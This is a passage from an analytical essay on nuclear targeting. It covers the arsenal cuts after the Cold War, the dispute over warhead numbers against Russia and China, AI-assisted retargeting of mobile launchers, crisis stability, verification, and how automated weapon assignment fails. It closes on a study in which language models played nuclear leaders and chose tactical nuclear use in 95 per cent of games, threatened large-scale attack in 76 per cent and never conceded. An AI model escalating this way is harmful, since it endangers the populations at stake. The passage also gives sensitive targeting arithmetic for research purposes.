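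*Burst Height Compensating Super Fuze* (2017) describes an earlier study of the fuse, in which officials calculated how many W76 warheads they would need against Russian targets if the START II treaty took effect. They took the treaty's lower limit as given and looked for a way to keep covering the targets with fewer warheads.

A weapon that planners no longer need may also go into storage. During the cuts of the 1990s, the United States kept thousands of warheads it had taken off missiles and bombers, in case Russia became hostile again. Kristensen calculated that, once START II was in force, the stored warheads would be enough to return the deployed force to START I levels. So even if reallocation led to a smaller deployed force, the total stockpile might stay the same.

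A more basic doubt is whether targets determine the size of an arsenal at all. A Federation of American Scientists study of force size argues that the number of weapons deployed in the Cold War was far more arbitrary than people care to admit, and did not come from careful calculation. The Pacific commander's representative had similarly complained that the planners of SIOP-62 found a use for every weapon they had. If planners choose targets to suit the available weapons, more efficient assignment will lengthen the target list.

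### What explains the cuts after the Cold War

American planners gained faster retargeting in the 1990s, and the arsenal shrank. AEI's *To Deter and Assure* puts the peak at about 13,600 deployed warheads in the late 1980s. President George W. Bush agreed with Russia on a ceiling of 2,200 in 2002, and New START lowered it to 1,550 in 2010. If faster retargeting had caused any of these cuts, officials might have mentioned it when they argued for faster retargeting or for the cuts.

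The order of events suggests that the cuts had causes other than automation. A Pentagon review reduced the targets in the war plan from about 16,000 in the mid-1980s to about 7,000 in 1991. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in July 1991, and President George H. W. Bush announced further unilateral cuts that September. According to Kristensen, those announcements confused the nuclear planners, who then tried to restore order to the process. REACT, the console that reduced retargeting time to minutes, was introduced after these events.

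U.S. Strategic Command's *Operational Requirements Documents for USSTRATCOM Strategic War Planning System* (1994), which covers the modernisation of its planning software, describes a "Living SIOP", a war plan that staff would update continually around a stable core of assignments instead of rebuilding it each time. The main benefits it lists include shorter planning times, the ability to plan regional nuclear strikes, better links with other military planning systems, and lower costs and staffing, but not a smaller arsenal. The document also attributes the expected fall in the number of targets to the START treaties' force reductions, whereas the argument for smaller arsenals assumes that fewer targets would lead to fewer weapons.

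Some planners proposed flexibility and cuts together. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported on a classified study for the head of Strategic Air Command by a group under former Air Force secretary Tom Reed. The group's 25 members wanted to reduce the roughly 11,000 long-range weapons on each side to about 5,000, well below the 8,500 that START I would have left. They also wanted more flexible war plans, partly to reach new targets, including a "Nuclear Expeditionary Force" for possible use against China and Third World countries.

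Flexibility may have made the cuts easier for planners to accept, as the Sun City study suggests. Strategic Command influenced the cuts, since the force it preferred in 1992 became the basis of START II and of the Pentagon's 1994 review. But treaties, presidential decisions and the end of the Cold War are enough to explain the reductions without faster retargeting. Large parts of the planning studies are still secret and could change this conclusion.

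### The dispute over Russia and China

With New START expired and China's arsenal growing, American experts now disagree about whether to reverse the cuts. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. It thinks China will probably match the United States in deployable warheads by the mid-2030s, according to the Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026). The US government has said little about how many weapons it wants in response. In the National Defense Strategy of January 2026, it promises to "modernize and adapt" the nuclear forces but gives few details, according to an Atlantic Council article.

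Those who want more deployed warheads point out that American weapons are aimed at Russian and Chinese ones, among other targets, so more Chinese missiles mean more targets. Planners used to assume that a force built for Russia could also handle the smaller threat from China, but they now worry about fighting both countries at once. The Heritage Foundation (2025) concludes that the arsenal must be larger and more varied than today's force of roughly 1,550 deployed strategic weapons.

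Payne and Schneider (2025), in *Deterrence Requirements and Low-Cost Nuclear Upload Options*, propose putting stored warheads back on existing missiles. They estimate that the Trident force could go from about 960 warheads to 1,626 within months, and the Minuteman force from 400 to 1,000 in three to four years. They cite a 2020 Congressional Budget Office estimate that loading the force to 3,500 warheads would cost the Defense Department about $100 million in one-time expenses. Some of the added warheads would be aimed at China's thousands of underground facilities. Others could be used to assign two warheads to one target, which would make up for poor accuracy.

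In *Optimal Deterrence*, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment agrees that the present force is too small to attack China's and Russia's nuclear forces at once, but concludes that the United States should stop planning to do so. It would aim only at conventional forces and the industries that support a war, and could cover both countries without more weapons. Acton argues that counterforce attacks could not protect the United States enough to make a real difference, since China and Russia can always build more weapons than it can destroy, and that if the United States adds warheads in reply, the three countries will end up in an arms race. Acton estimates that the United States could add about 1,000 warheads fairly soon, but would probably have to wait until the early 2040s for a further large increase.

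Defenders of counterforce reply that Russian and Chinese leaders value their nuclear forces highly, so threatening to destroy those forces is a strong deterrent. They also say that counterforce reassures American allies. Acton answers that an all-out attack on conventional forces and industry would already destroy either country as a functioning state, and that new weapons reassure allies only for a while. Acton's answer on deterrence is persuasive for an all-out war. It is less decisive for those who value counterforce because it might save some American lives. Acton responds to them that counterforce makes such a war more likely.

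Other critics of a build-up propose different changes to the targets. In the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), Lieber and Press call the counterforce-only doctrine "a costly fiction", because a massive attack on military targets would kill millions of civilians anyway. They would have the United States threaten military targets in some situations and cities in the most extreme ones, whereas Acton rules out deliberate attacks on the population. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2024) argues that a strategy limited to deterring nuclear attack would let the United States halve both its arsenal and the number of targets in its war plans.

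The United States may also be able to keep its present policy without a larger force, at least for some years. Another Atlantic Council article cites an analysis from President Obama's second term, which found that the country could still meet its main targeting objectives with about a third fewer deployed weapons than New START allowed. That would leave around 500 of the allowed weapons to cover the growth in China's force. In *Restrain and Hedge*, Bowen (2026) asks whether fielding more weapons might even make the United States less secure.

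Outsiders cannot easily settle the numerical part of this dispute. The *Nuclear Targeting Project* (2026), run by the Federation of American Scientists with the Natural Resources Defense Council, calls the public basis for sizing the force largely subjective, abstract or hidden by secrecy. The project plans to estimate how many targets the United States may threaten in Russia and China, and what arsenal each objective would require.

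### What flexible assignment would add to either case

Better reallocation could weaken the case for more warheads. The Obama-era analysis would leave roughly 500 warheads for China. With the reliability and damage figures from the 100-target example, these would cover about 250 targets if sent in pairs, or some 450 if headquarters could see and replace every failure. Better reallocation could matter most in the next few years, because the National Institute for Public Policy's *A New Strategic Review* (2025) finds that the available weapons will largely limit any change to the force until the early 2030s. Software could change sooner, although a hardened communications network might take as long to build as new weapons.

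The gain would not meet every need that Payne and Schneider describe. Replacing failed missiles does not help when a warhead arrives but lands too far from its target. If an arriving warhead had a 70 per cent chance of destroying a buried target, replacing every failed missile would raise the expected damage to 70 per cent at most, whereas two missiles without replacement would achieve 86 per cent.

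Using one reserve for targets in both Russia and China would save few missiles, because the reserves are already small compared with the number of targets. With 100 targets in each country, two separate forces would need 117 missiles each, or 234 in total. A single force would need 231, and every missile in its reserve would have to be able to reach both countries. The United States might also keep the reserves separate so that it had enough weapons left to deter China after a war with Russia.

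Changing the targets has a larger and more dependable effect. In the 100-target example, dropping half the targets saves 100 of the 200 missiles, while perfect replacement saves 83, and it works even if every communications link fails. Replacement could then reduce the remaining 100 missiles to 60. But a government that followed Acton's advice would have less reason to want replacement. Its limited strikes would aim to frighten an opponent into stopping, which takes fewer weapons than destroying the opponent's forces, and it would seldom matter much if one target survived.

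## Retargeting against mobile forces and the fear of a first strike

Assigning weapons in near real time matters most against targets that move. Planners can choose a missile for the buried command post Kestrel months ahead, but a truck-mounted missile launcher may drive away before a warhead reaches it. Russia and China count on mobile launchers and submarines to survive an attack and strike back. A country that could find and hit these forces fast enough might disarm its opponent, and an opponent who feared this might strike first.

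### How delay enlarges the area to attack

Suppose a satellite photographs a mobile launcher called Heron at noon. Heron can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction. Analysts take 15 minutes to recognise the launcher in the image, staff take 10 minutes to choose a missile and approve the change, and the crew takes 5 minutes to load the target and launch. The flight takes another 30 minutes. When the warhead arrives at one o'clock, Heron could be anywhere within 40 kilometres of where it was photographed.

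The area of this circle is π × (speed × delay)², so it grows with the square of the delay. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 5 kilometres, the attacker needs at least 64 warheads to cover the circle.

| What changes | Delay | Radius | Warheads needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 minutes | 40 km | 64 |
| Choosing and approving take no time | 50 minutes | 33 km | 45 |
| Nothing before launch takes any time | 30 minutes | 20 km | 16 |
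| The flight takes 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 27 km | 29 |
| No time before launch and a 10-minute flight | 10 minutes | 7 km | 2 |

Each figure is one area divided by the other. The number of warheads needed would be higher, because circles must overlap to leave no gaps. The last row, for example, would take four.

Instant assignment saves the attacker 19 of the 64 warheads, and instant recognition and loading save another 29. Algorithms cannot shorten the missile's flight, during which Heron can travel 20 kilometres and the attacker cannot redirect the missile. The attacker can shorten the flight only by firing from closer. According to Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a submarine's missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes.

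Ten more minutes of human review would also raise the number of warheads needed from 64 to 88. Commanders have the strongest reason to skip this review when targets are mobile. Like Austin Long, Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, considers AI riskier for choosing targets in real time than in advance.

The square rule assumes open country. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green 2014) points out that a Soviet SS-25 mobile missile weighed more than 100 tons and could use only certain roads. If Heron has to stay on one straight road, it is somewhere on an 80-kilometre stretch, which eight warheads would cover. Knowing the roads can therefore save more warheads than instant assignment does.

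Fast retargeting was partly an answer to this problem. In July 1985, according to Long and Green, a presidential directive called for an urgent programme to attack mobile targets, with the aim of being able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the Soviet mobile force. Intercepted radio signals could place a launcher only within an area several kilometres across, so missiles would have had to blanket that area before the launcher left. By 1988, Air Force studies suggested that new procedures could retarget ten Minuteman missiles in just under 12 minutes, and the REACT consoles followed in the 1990s.

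### The claim that AI could make a disarming strike feasible

Many analysts have regarded mobile missiles as nearly impossible to target. They often cite the 1991 Gulf War, when the United States flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's Scud launchers without one confirmed kill. Long and Green think the comparison is misleading because American intelligence had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places beforehand and Iraqi crews avoided radio. Conventional bombs also require a more exact location than nuclear missiles do. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time.

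Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) that AI, combined with drones, satellites and hacked phones, can now track and destroy moving targets. He compares the tracking to the way car insurers use a phone app to learn a customer's driving habits. The comparison explains the method well, but insurance customers agree to install the app, while missile crews would be tracked without their consent.

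*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI helps a country locate its opponent's warheads, missiles and submarines, a preventive strike becomes more feasible and all nuclear powers move closer to hair-trigger alert.

Pimpale gives the most detailed version of the argument that AI could make a successful first strike possible. An attacker would have to find the submarines and mobile launchers, destroy the silos, prevent a launch on warning (firing before the enemy's warheads land) and intercept whatever survived. Pimpale argues that cost, not physics, has made this impossible so far, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by doing most of the engineering and office work. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford dense networks of radar satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

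Pimpale's own figures suggest that a tenfold cost cut would be difficult. At two American launch companies, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending, and production for 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale expects some savings in production, since it includes office work and components whose price mostly reflects engineering, but the forecast depends on very large savings.

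Automated assignment plays a small part in these arguments. Most of the gain would come from better sensors, faster analysis of their data and cheaper weapons. In a surprise attack, automated assignment might hardly matter. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so planners could assign weapons to them in advance. Fast reassignment becomes valuable once a crisis has begun and the launchers have left their garrisons.

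### Why such a strike could still fail

An attacker has to destroy almost all of an opponent's launchers at once. If the opponent has 50 launchers and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, an average of 2.5 survive, and the chance of destroying all 50 is only 8 per cent. To have a 50 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need an almost 99 per cent chance against each.

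Submarines are even harder to find. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers research organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could make the attack pointless. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are getting noisier, and a defender can play recordings of a submarine to confuse listeners. Winter-Levy cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain dependable for at least another 20 years.

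This reply is weaker for China. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes Chinese missile submarines as about a hundred times noisier than American and Russian ones, and China normally keeps only one of its six on patrol. The United States also tracked many Soviet submarines during the Cold War, when they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic.

Simple measures can make launchers harder to target. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the same interview, mentioned netting, decoys and moving under cloud. Winter-Levy added that launchers could drive faster. In the Heron example, doubling a launcher's speed from 40 to 80 kilometres an hour cancels the benefit of halving the delay. MacDonald (2023) argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that other researchers assume crews will operate their launchers badly, and so greatly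 underestimate how hard the launchers are to track.

Pimpale accepts that a defender could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but expects a country with better AI to counter them faster. The disagreement is therefore about whether cheap countermeasures keep working against an opponent who learns quickly. A decoy that fools one satellite may not fool several kinds of sensor, though a tunnel hides a launcher from most of them.

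The defender can also launch on warning. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Faster assignment lets the attacker launch sooner, but it doesn't shorten the defender's warning, which begins at launch. In Pimpale's scenario, the attacker therefore fires from submarines near the coast, so its missiles arrive in less than 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and respond. China has only three early-warning satellites, according to CSIS, so it may find launching on warning harder than Russia would.

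Nobody can rehearse a full disarming strike against the real target. Lalwani doubted that a president would trust an AI system to have found every Chinese nuclear weapon. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, similarly concludes that a large technological lead could make such a strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk.

Israel claimed that its attack on Iran in June 2025 destroyed 120 missile launchers, about a third of Iran's force. The attack followed years of espionage and used drones that Israel had smuggled into the country. Iran's first two waves of retaliation still included 150 missiles. Destroying a third of the launchers was a success against conventional missiles, but the same result against nuclear missiles would have been a catastrophe for the attacker. Weapons that wait near a target also largely avoid the flight delay, but CSIS notes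 that aircraft and drones could not count on being able to wait over China.

CSIS used a model by Wu Riqiang to estimate how much of China's nuclear force would survive an American nuclear attack. CSIS expects that no silos would survive an attack today. In the 2030s, if American surveillance kept improving, an attack on a larger Chinese mobile force on high alert might leave at most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads. Each warhead would have a yield of 425 kilotons, enough to devastate a city. CSIS considers it dangerous for the United States to try to exploit this advantage, partly because the attack would use up warheads needed to deter Russia.

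### How faster reassignment could calm a crisis

Strategic stability, in the narrow sense, means that no country has an incentive to attempt a disarming first strike. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reviews arguments about whether automation would help or harm it. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who are among the optimists, suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response because new weapons left so little time to react. Their proposal concerns automating the response itself, and few scholars agree with it.

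Automated assignment offers a more modest benefit, which is to make better use of the missiles that survive an attack. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and plans to retaliate against 50 targets, with two missiles for each. An attack destroys 60 missiles at random, and the other 40 all work. Under the original plan, those 40 would still cover about 32 targets, including about 13 of the 20 most important. If headquarters can reassign them, they can cover 40 targets, including all 20 of the most important. Leaders who know this have less reason to launch before they are sure that an attack is real.

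Retargeting helps less when losses are very heavy. If only five missiles survive, they cover about five targets with or without retargeting, although headquarters could use it to choose better targets. A country that expects to lose nearly all its missiles would therefore still feel pressure to launch early.

### How it could make a crisis worse

An opponent cannot assume that the software is only for retaliation, because the program that reassigns 40 surviving missiles could also send 100 intact ones after launchers that have just moved. Chinese military researchers already worry about the speed of American decisions. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies. In one, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could cut American nuclear decision-making from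 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". If the 30 minutes before launch in the Heron example fell to 90 seconds, the attacker would need 18 warheads instead of 64.

The studies are evidence of Chinese fears, not of what American systems can do, but fear alone can change what China does in a crisis. It might send its launchers out earlier or prepare to fire on warning. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), Bracken calls a full dispersal of mobile missiles a dangerous threshold that no country has crossed. A country might disperse its missiles to protect them or to show resolve, but its opponent could take the move as preparation for an attack and strike first.

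The same software can give one country more reason to wait after a warning and its opponent more reason to launch. Let *W* be the harm a country suffers if its leader waits through a real attack, and *F* the harm if the leader launches because of a false alarm. Launching has the lower expected harm only if the probability that the attack is real is above *F* ÷ (*F* + *W*). If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If reassignment cuts the harm from waiting to a quarter, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. But if it also makes the opponent's launchers easier to hit, so that waiting does the opponent four times as much harm, the opponent's threshold falls to 20 per cent. Real leaders face this choice without knowing these numbers.

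### Which effect is likely to be stronger

A country that strikes first can reassign missiles with its headquarters and whole communications network intact, while one that retaliates has to use whatever survives the attack. Jackson doubted that the critical satellites and sensors would survive. Unless a country protects these systems, the software helps it more in a first strike than in retaliation, so its opponent has good reason to see the software as a threat.

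The opponent's forces also matter. An opponent with enough safe submarines can tolerate losing its launchers and has little reason to hurry. But if it depends on launchers that sensors can follow, every minute the attacker saves in assigning weapons makes waiting more dangerous. Without such sensors, fast assignment adds little to the threat, because the attacker doesn't know where to send its missiles.

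On these assumptions, faster reassignment would be more likely to destabilize a crisis between the United States and China than one between the United States and Russia, because Russia's submarines are quieter than China's. That could change if China built quieter submarines or a better warning system. *Emerging Technologies and Challenges to Nuclear Stability* notes that new technology could also protect nuclear forces by improving deception, communications and attack warning.

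Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, found that China could not be sure its DF-31 missiles would survive an American nuclear attack, but also that simple countermeasures might defeat the radar satellites that the United States had proposed for tracking them. This uncertainty should discourage an American president from attacking, but it does little to reassure Chinese planners, who have to prepare for the possibility that the satellites work.

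### The pressure to build more

In the Heron example, an attacker would need 64 warheads for each launcher if the launchers were far enough apart. Attacking 50 of them would take 3,200 warheads, more than the United States has deployed. If the attacker cuts the delay from 60 minutes to 30, it needs only 800. To raise that number back to 3,200, the defender would need 200 launchers, or 150 convincing decoys beside the original 50. Halving the delay therefore puts pressure on the defender to quadruple its launchers, although decoys or faster trucks could offset the change without any new warheads.

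Nimra Javed, a Pakistani researcher, expects this pressure to be strongest on countries with small arsenals. In *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Javed argues that these countries cannot tell how many launchers and decoys they need, because the number depends on the opponent's software as well as its weapons.

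AI may not be the main reason China's arsenal is growing. Bracken suggested in 2020 that a forecast doubling of China's forces might reflect China's understanding of AI-directed search. Since then, China has built about 320 silos, which would be a poor response to better tracking because their locations are fixed and known. But an attacker would have to use up warheads to destroy them, and the missiles inside can launch quickly. CSIS finds several, often conflicting, motives behind the build-up.

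### Why treaties cannot count software

Arms control treaties have mostly limited things that outsiders can count. Under New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, an attacker who needed 64 warheads per launcher could cover 24 launchers, while one who needed 16 could cover 96. An inspector who counted the two forces' missiles, silos and submarines might find no difference.

Satellites cannot observe software the way they can observe a silo under construction. Lin argues that inspections would help little, because an inspector would have to examine the code actually running on a computer, and a determined country could disguise its purpose. Lin concludes that limits on military AI cannot be verified. Limits on assignment software would be especially hard to verify because it runs on an ordinary desktop computer and has legitimate uses in planning and retaliation. Spies and defectors might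 reveal what the software can do, as Bracken notes, but a government could hardly rely on them to verify a treaty.

Some researchers hope to solve part of the problem with controls on AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that chips could help a country prove that its AI development will not undermine others' nuclear deterrents. Such controls might reveal or limit the training of large models to find launchers. They would do little to restrict assignment software, which needs no special chips.

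A treaty could instead limit the visible equipment that makes fast assignment dangerous. Pimpale suggests caps on satellite constellations and interceptors, but doubts that the leading country would accept them. Radar satellites also have many peaceful uses. Javed proposes that countries promise not to use AI targeting systems against strategic infrastructure, but admits that this would be hard to verify. Countries could more easily check compliance with limits on behaviour, such as keeping missile submarines away from each other's coasts, though they might cheat with their quietest submarines.

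Even limits on the number of launchers may become harder to negotiate. To verify a limit, a country has to show its opponent how many launchers it has and often where it bases them. If it fears that software will turn this information into targets, it has a reason to refuse. As Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) observe in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, the old agreements are gone, so negotiators would have to settle this before they could agree on new limits.

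## How an automated assignment can go wrong

In arguments about nuclear targeting, people often use "AI" to mean three kinds of software. An optimiser solves a problem that people have stated in full, such as which missile should strike the buried command post Kestrel when every target has a given value. A learned model estimates facts from examples, such as whether a satellite image shows a bunker. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes text, and staff could ask it to propose or rank attack plans.

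| Software | How it typically fails | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | It finds the best answer to the wrong problem, or runs out of time | Compare its plans with known answers, and check each plan against the written limits |
| Learned model | It makes mistakes on cases unlike its examples | Measure its error rate on new cases, including decoys |
| Language model | Its answer changes with the wording, or when someone repeats the question | Ask the same question many times in different ways and compare the answers |

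Optimisers are the easiest to test. On a small problem, a tester can work out every possible plan and check whether the program picked the best one. On a large problem, an exact method calculates how far its plan could be from the best.

To be 95 per cent confident that a learned model errs less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need to run it on about 3,000 cases without an error. Those cases should resemble the war in which the model will be used, but few countries have thousands of wartime images of an enemy's launchers.

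When targets are rare, even a model with a low error rate can report many false ones. Suppose a region contains 20 mobile launchers and 2,000 ordinary trucks, and a model finds 19 of the launchers but mislabels 1 per cent of the trucks as launchers. It then reports 39 launchers, of which 20 are trucks. An optimiser that receives this list will assign missiles to all 39.

### Errors in the inputs

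Peacetime tests give only rough estimates of a missile's reliability, and an optimiser makes the problem worse by favouring weapons that happened to test well. Suppose four types of missile all have a true reliability of 0.85, and the services test each type ten times. Through luck alone, the best result among the four types will be 0.95 on average. A program that uses this figure overestimates how many missiles will work, counting 95 in every 100 when the true number is about 85. Statisticians can reduce this error by moving each estimate towards the average for all types, especially when there have been few tests.

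A launch can fail even when the missile works, because the crew may not receive the order or carry it out. SI 526-01, Strategic Command's instruction on testing, requires the services to measure how reliably crews receive a valid order and complete every step in time to launch. But the instruction leaves this figure out of the probability of arrival, and therefore out of damage expectancy. In Hayes's example, a weapon works 90 per cent of the time and its crew has an 85 per cent chance of receiving the order and acting on it, which gives a combined probability of 76.5 per cent.

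If a program leaves out the chance that the launch order reaches the weapon, planners will overestimate the damage. When that chance is the same for every weapon, a plan with one missile per target is still the best one, but when it differs, the program can choose the wrong weapon. Suppose a submarine's missile has a calculated damage expectancy of 0.63 against a target and a silo's missile has 0.60, so the program chooses the submarine's. If the order has an 85 per cent chance of reaching the submarine and a 98 per cent chance of reaching the silo, the true figures are 0.54 and 0.59, and the silo's missile was the better choice.

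A shared radio link, like a bad batch of fuses, can make missiles fail together. Suppose two missiles attack the same target, each with a damage expectancy of 0.60 when its link works. Their combined damage expectancy is 0.76 if each has its own link with a 15 per cent chance of failing, but 0.71 if they share one such link. A program that leaves out the links rates both plans equally.

### Whether the figures breed false confidence

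In March 2026, Hayes argued that such figures overstate how well the command system would work in a war. According to Hayes, they create an "illusion of control" and make American commanders, especially the President, more inclined to use nuclear weapons.

Strategic Command grades the radio link between its airborne command posts and the missile silos on the previous 12 months of exercises. A link that works 99 per cent of the time is satisfactory, and one below 96 per cent is unacceptable. In these exercises, no enemy destroys transmitters or command posts. Hayes cites Ashton Carter, later the US Secretary of Defense, who argued in 1987 that no single probability could describe communications during a nuclear attack. Links would fail and sometimes recover as aircraft moved out of range, generators ran out of fuel and explosions disturbed the atmosphere.

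The services also choose their own methods for calculating the reliability of command procedures. Suppose crews in two services each succeeded in all of their first ten tests and in eight of their next ten. A service that counts every test would report 0.90, while one that counts only the latest ten would report 0.80. A program comparing weapons from the two services would treat this as a real difference in reliability.

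However, adding the missing factor to the formula would not solve the problem. If crews receive and carry out 99 per cent of orders in exercises, a hardware reliability of 0.90 falls only to 0.89. The result would look more complete but would still describe peacetime. (The 85 per cent in Hayes's example is only an illustration.) Hayes objects to leaving the factor out but agrees with Carter that nobody can give it a meaningful wartime value. Planners could instead try a range of values and prefer a plan that still does reasonably well at the low end.

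The claim about people has much less evidence behind it. Hayes describes no decision in which a president or commander relied on these figures, and no experiment on how officers respond to them. Testimony by General John Hyten, then the head of Strategic Command, suggests confidence mixed with doubt. He told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear forces once in 27 months, but that he could not really explain why the system was so reliable. A president who has 15 minutes to choose an option may never see a damage expectancy. The figures are more likely to distort a program's plan, because the program uses whatever number it receives, whereas an experienced officer may know that the number comes from peacetime exercises.

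### An aim that nobody wrote down

Even with accurate inputs, an optimiser can choose a plan that the president would reject. Suppose a president orders a strike on twenty targets and wants to keep Norland, the enemy's nuclear-armed neighbour, out of the war. None of the twenty flight paths crosses Norland, so nobody writes a rule about flying over it. Missile 7 then fails, and the program has two reserve missiles that could take over its target, Kestrel, which is worth 10.

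| Reserve | Damage expectancy | Expected value destroyed | Flight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile 21 | 0.63 | 6.3 | Over Norland |
| Missile 22 | 0.55 | 5.5 | Over the open sea |

The program chooses Missile 21, which has the higher score and breaks no written rule. Norland's radars detect a missile coming towards the country, and its leaders have a few minutes to decide whether they are under attack.

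The original plan avoided Norland only because of where the missiles and targets were. With a rule against crossing Norland, the plan would have lost only 0.8 points, but someone would have had to think of adding the rule. A human planner in a hurry could make the same mistake, although one who knew the region's politics might notice the flight path.

Staff can look for such gaps before a crisis by simulating failures and reading the plans that the program produces. With twenty missiles, there are 20 ways for one to fail and 190 for two, so staff would have 210 revised plans to read. They could not read a plan for every combination of failures, because there are more than a million. Staff would have found the Norland problem by simulating the failure of Missile 7, if the display had shown flight paths.

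### A working missile reported as failed

A program can also make a bad change because it has wrong information about its own side's weapons. In the airfield and harbour example, each target is worth 10 points. The best plan sends Weapon 1 to the harbour and Weapon 2 to the airfield, for an expected 16. Suppose headquarters receives a report that Weapon 2 has failed. Weapon 1 alone would do slightly better against the airfield than against the harbour, so the program moves it there. If the report is wrong, both weapons strike the airfield and neither strikes the harbour.

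| Actual state of Weapon 2 | Weapon 1 stays on the harbour | Weapon 1 moves to the airfield |
|---|---|---|
| It has failed | 8 | 9 |
| It works | 16 | 9.8 |

Moving Weapon 1 gains one point if the report is true and loses 6.2 if it is false, so the move is worthwhile only if the report is at least 86 per cent likely to be true. A program that treats every report as fact would always make the move.

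Headquarters may have to infer from silence that a missile has failed. In the earlier example, where headquarters lost one report in five, only 10 of the 28 silent missiles had failed, so a silent missile had a 36 per cent chance of having failed. If a second, independent channel is also silent, the chance rises to 74 per cent, and with a third it rises to 93 per cent. In this example, the program should wait for silence on all three before treating a missile as failed. But if jamming or an enemy attack cuts all three channels at once, silence on the second and third adds little evidence that the missile failed.

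Even a program that correctly accounts for the chance that a missile has failed may send two warheads to one target. Suppose there is a 36 per cent chance that Missile 7, aimed at Kestrel, has failed, and every missile has a damage expectancy of 0.6. Sending a reserve missile to Kestrel adds an expected 3.4 points, while sending it to an uncovered target worth 5 points adds only 3. The program therefore assigns the reserve to Kestrel, although Missile 7 is probably on its way there.

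The score also leaves out other effects of a second explosion, which may add to the fallout on a nearby town and lead the enemy to think the attack is larger than the President intended. If the President wants only one warhead to strike Kestrel, staff have to enter that limit as a separate rule in the program. A report that Missile 7 did launch doesn't help if it arrives after the reserve missile has left.

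### How well people catch the errors

An officer who reviews each change might catch some of these errors, but might miss others because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a program's advice even when other information shows that it is wrong. The officer might also reject good advice because it comes from a program, a tendency called algorithm aversion.

The evidence on automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine tested paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Among experts doing tasks like their normal work, the evidence was much weaker or absent. Missile officers are trained experts, so they may be less prone to it, but none of them has reviewed changes during a nuclear war.

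A better test would use officers and the actual task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, has a suitable design. Participants decide whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, receive a recommendation from an "AI" or a human analyst that is sometimes wrong, and then decide again. The same method could measure how often officers choose the right replacement for Missile 7 but switch after seeing a program's wrong choice.

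Such a test should count the good changes that officers reject as well as the errors they miss. Suppose 10 of a program's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. An officer who catches half the errors but rejects 2 per cent of the good recommendations prevents five errors and blocks about 20 good changes. That may be worthwhile if an error could bring Norland into the war and a blocked change only leaves a radar station standing.

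Review also takes time, and AI has greatly reduced the time and staff needed for conventional targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that 20 people in a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. They also quote Admiral Brad Cooper, who said in March 2026 that AI tools could do in seconds what used to take hours or days, but that people would always make the final decision to shoot.

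If 2,000 people process 1,000 targets in an eight-hour day, each target gets 16 hours of human work. With 20 people, each target gets less than 10 minutes. These figures don't show how long a person spends checking each target. Much of the work removed may have been copying data between systems, which software can do without harm, but the rest may have included checks by people who would have noticed that a target was a hospital.

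Nuclear reassignment could leave even less time. If six missiles fail and their replacements must launch within four minutes, one officer reviewing all six changes has an average of 40 seconds for each. That is hardly enough time to check a flight path, a fallout estimate and the status of another missile.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The most widely reported experiment on AI and nuclear weapons tested language models, not assignment software. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

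Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither model could see the other's choice before making its own. Sometimes a simulated accident replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

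Payne reports tactical nuclear use (limited strikes short of all-out war) in 95 per cent of the games and threats of a large-scale nuclear attack in 76 per cent. The models never chose any of the eight concessions. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of large-scale attack | All-out nuclear war |
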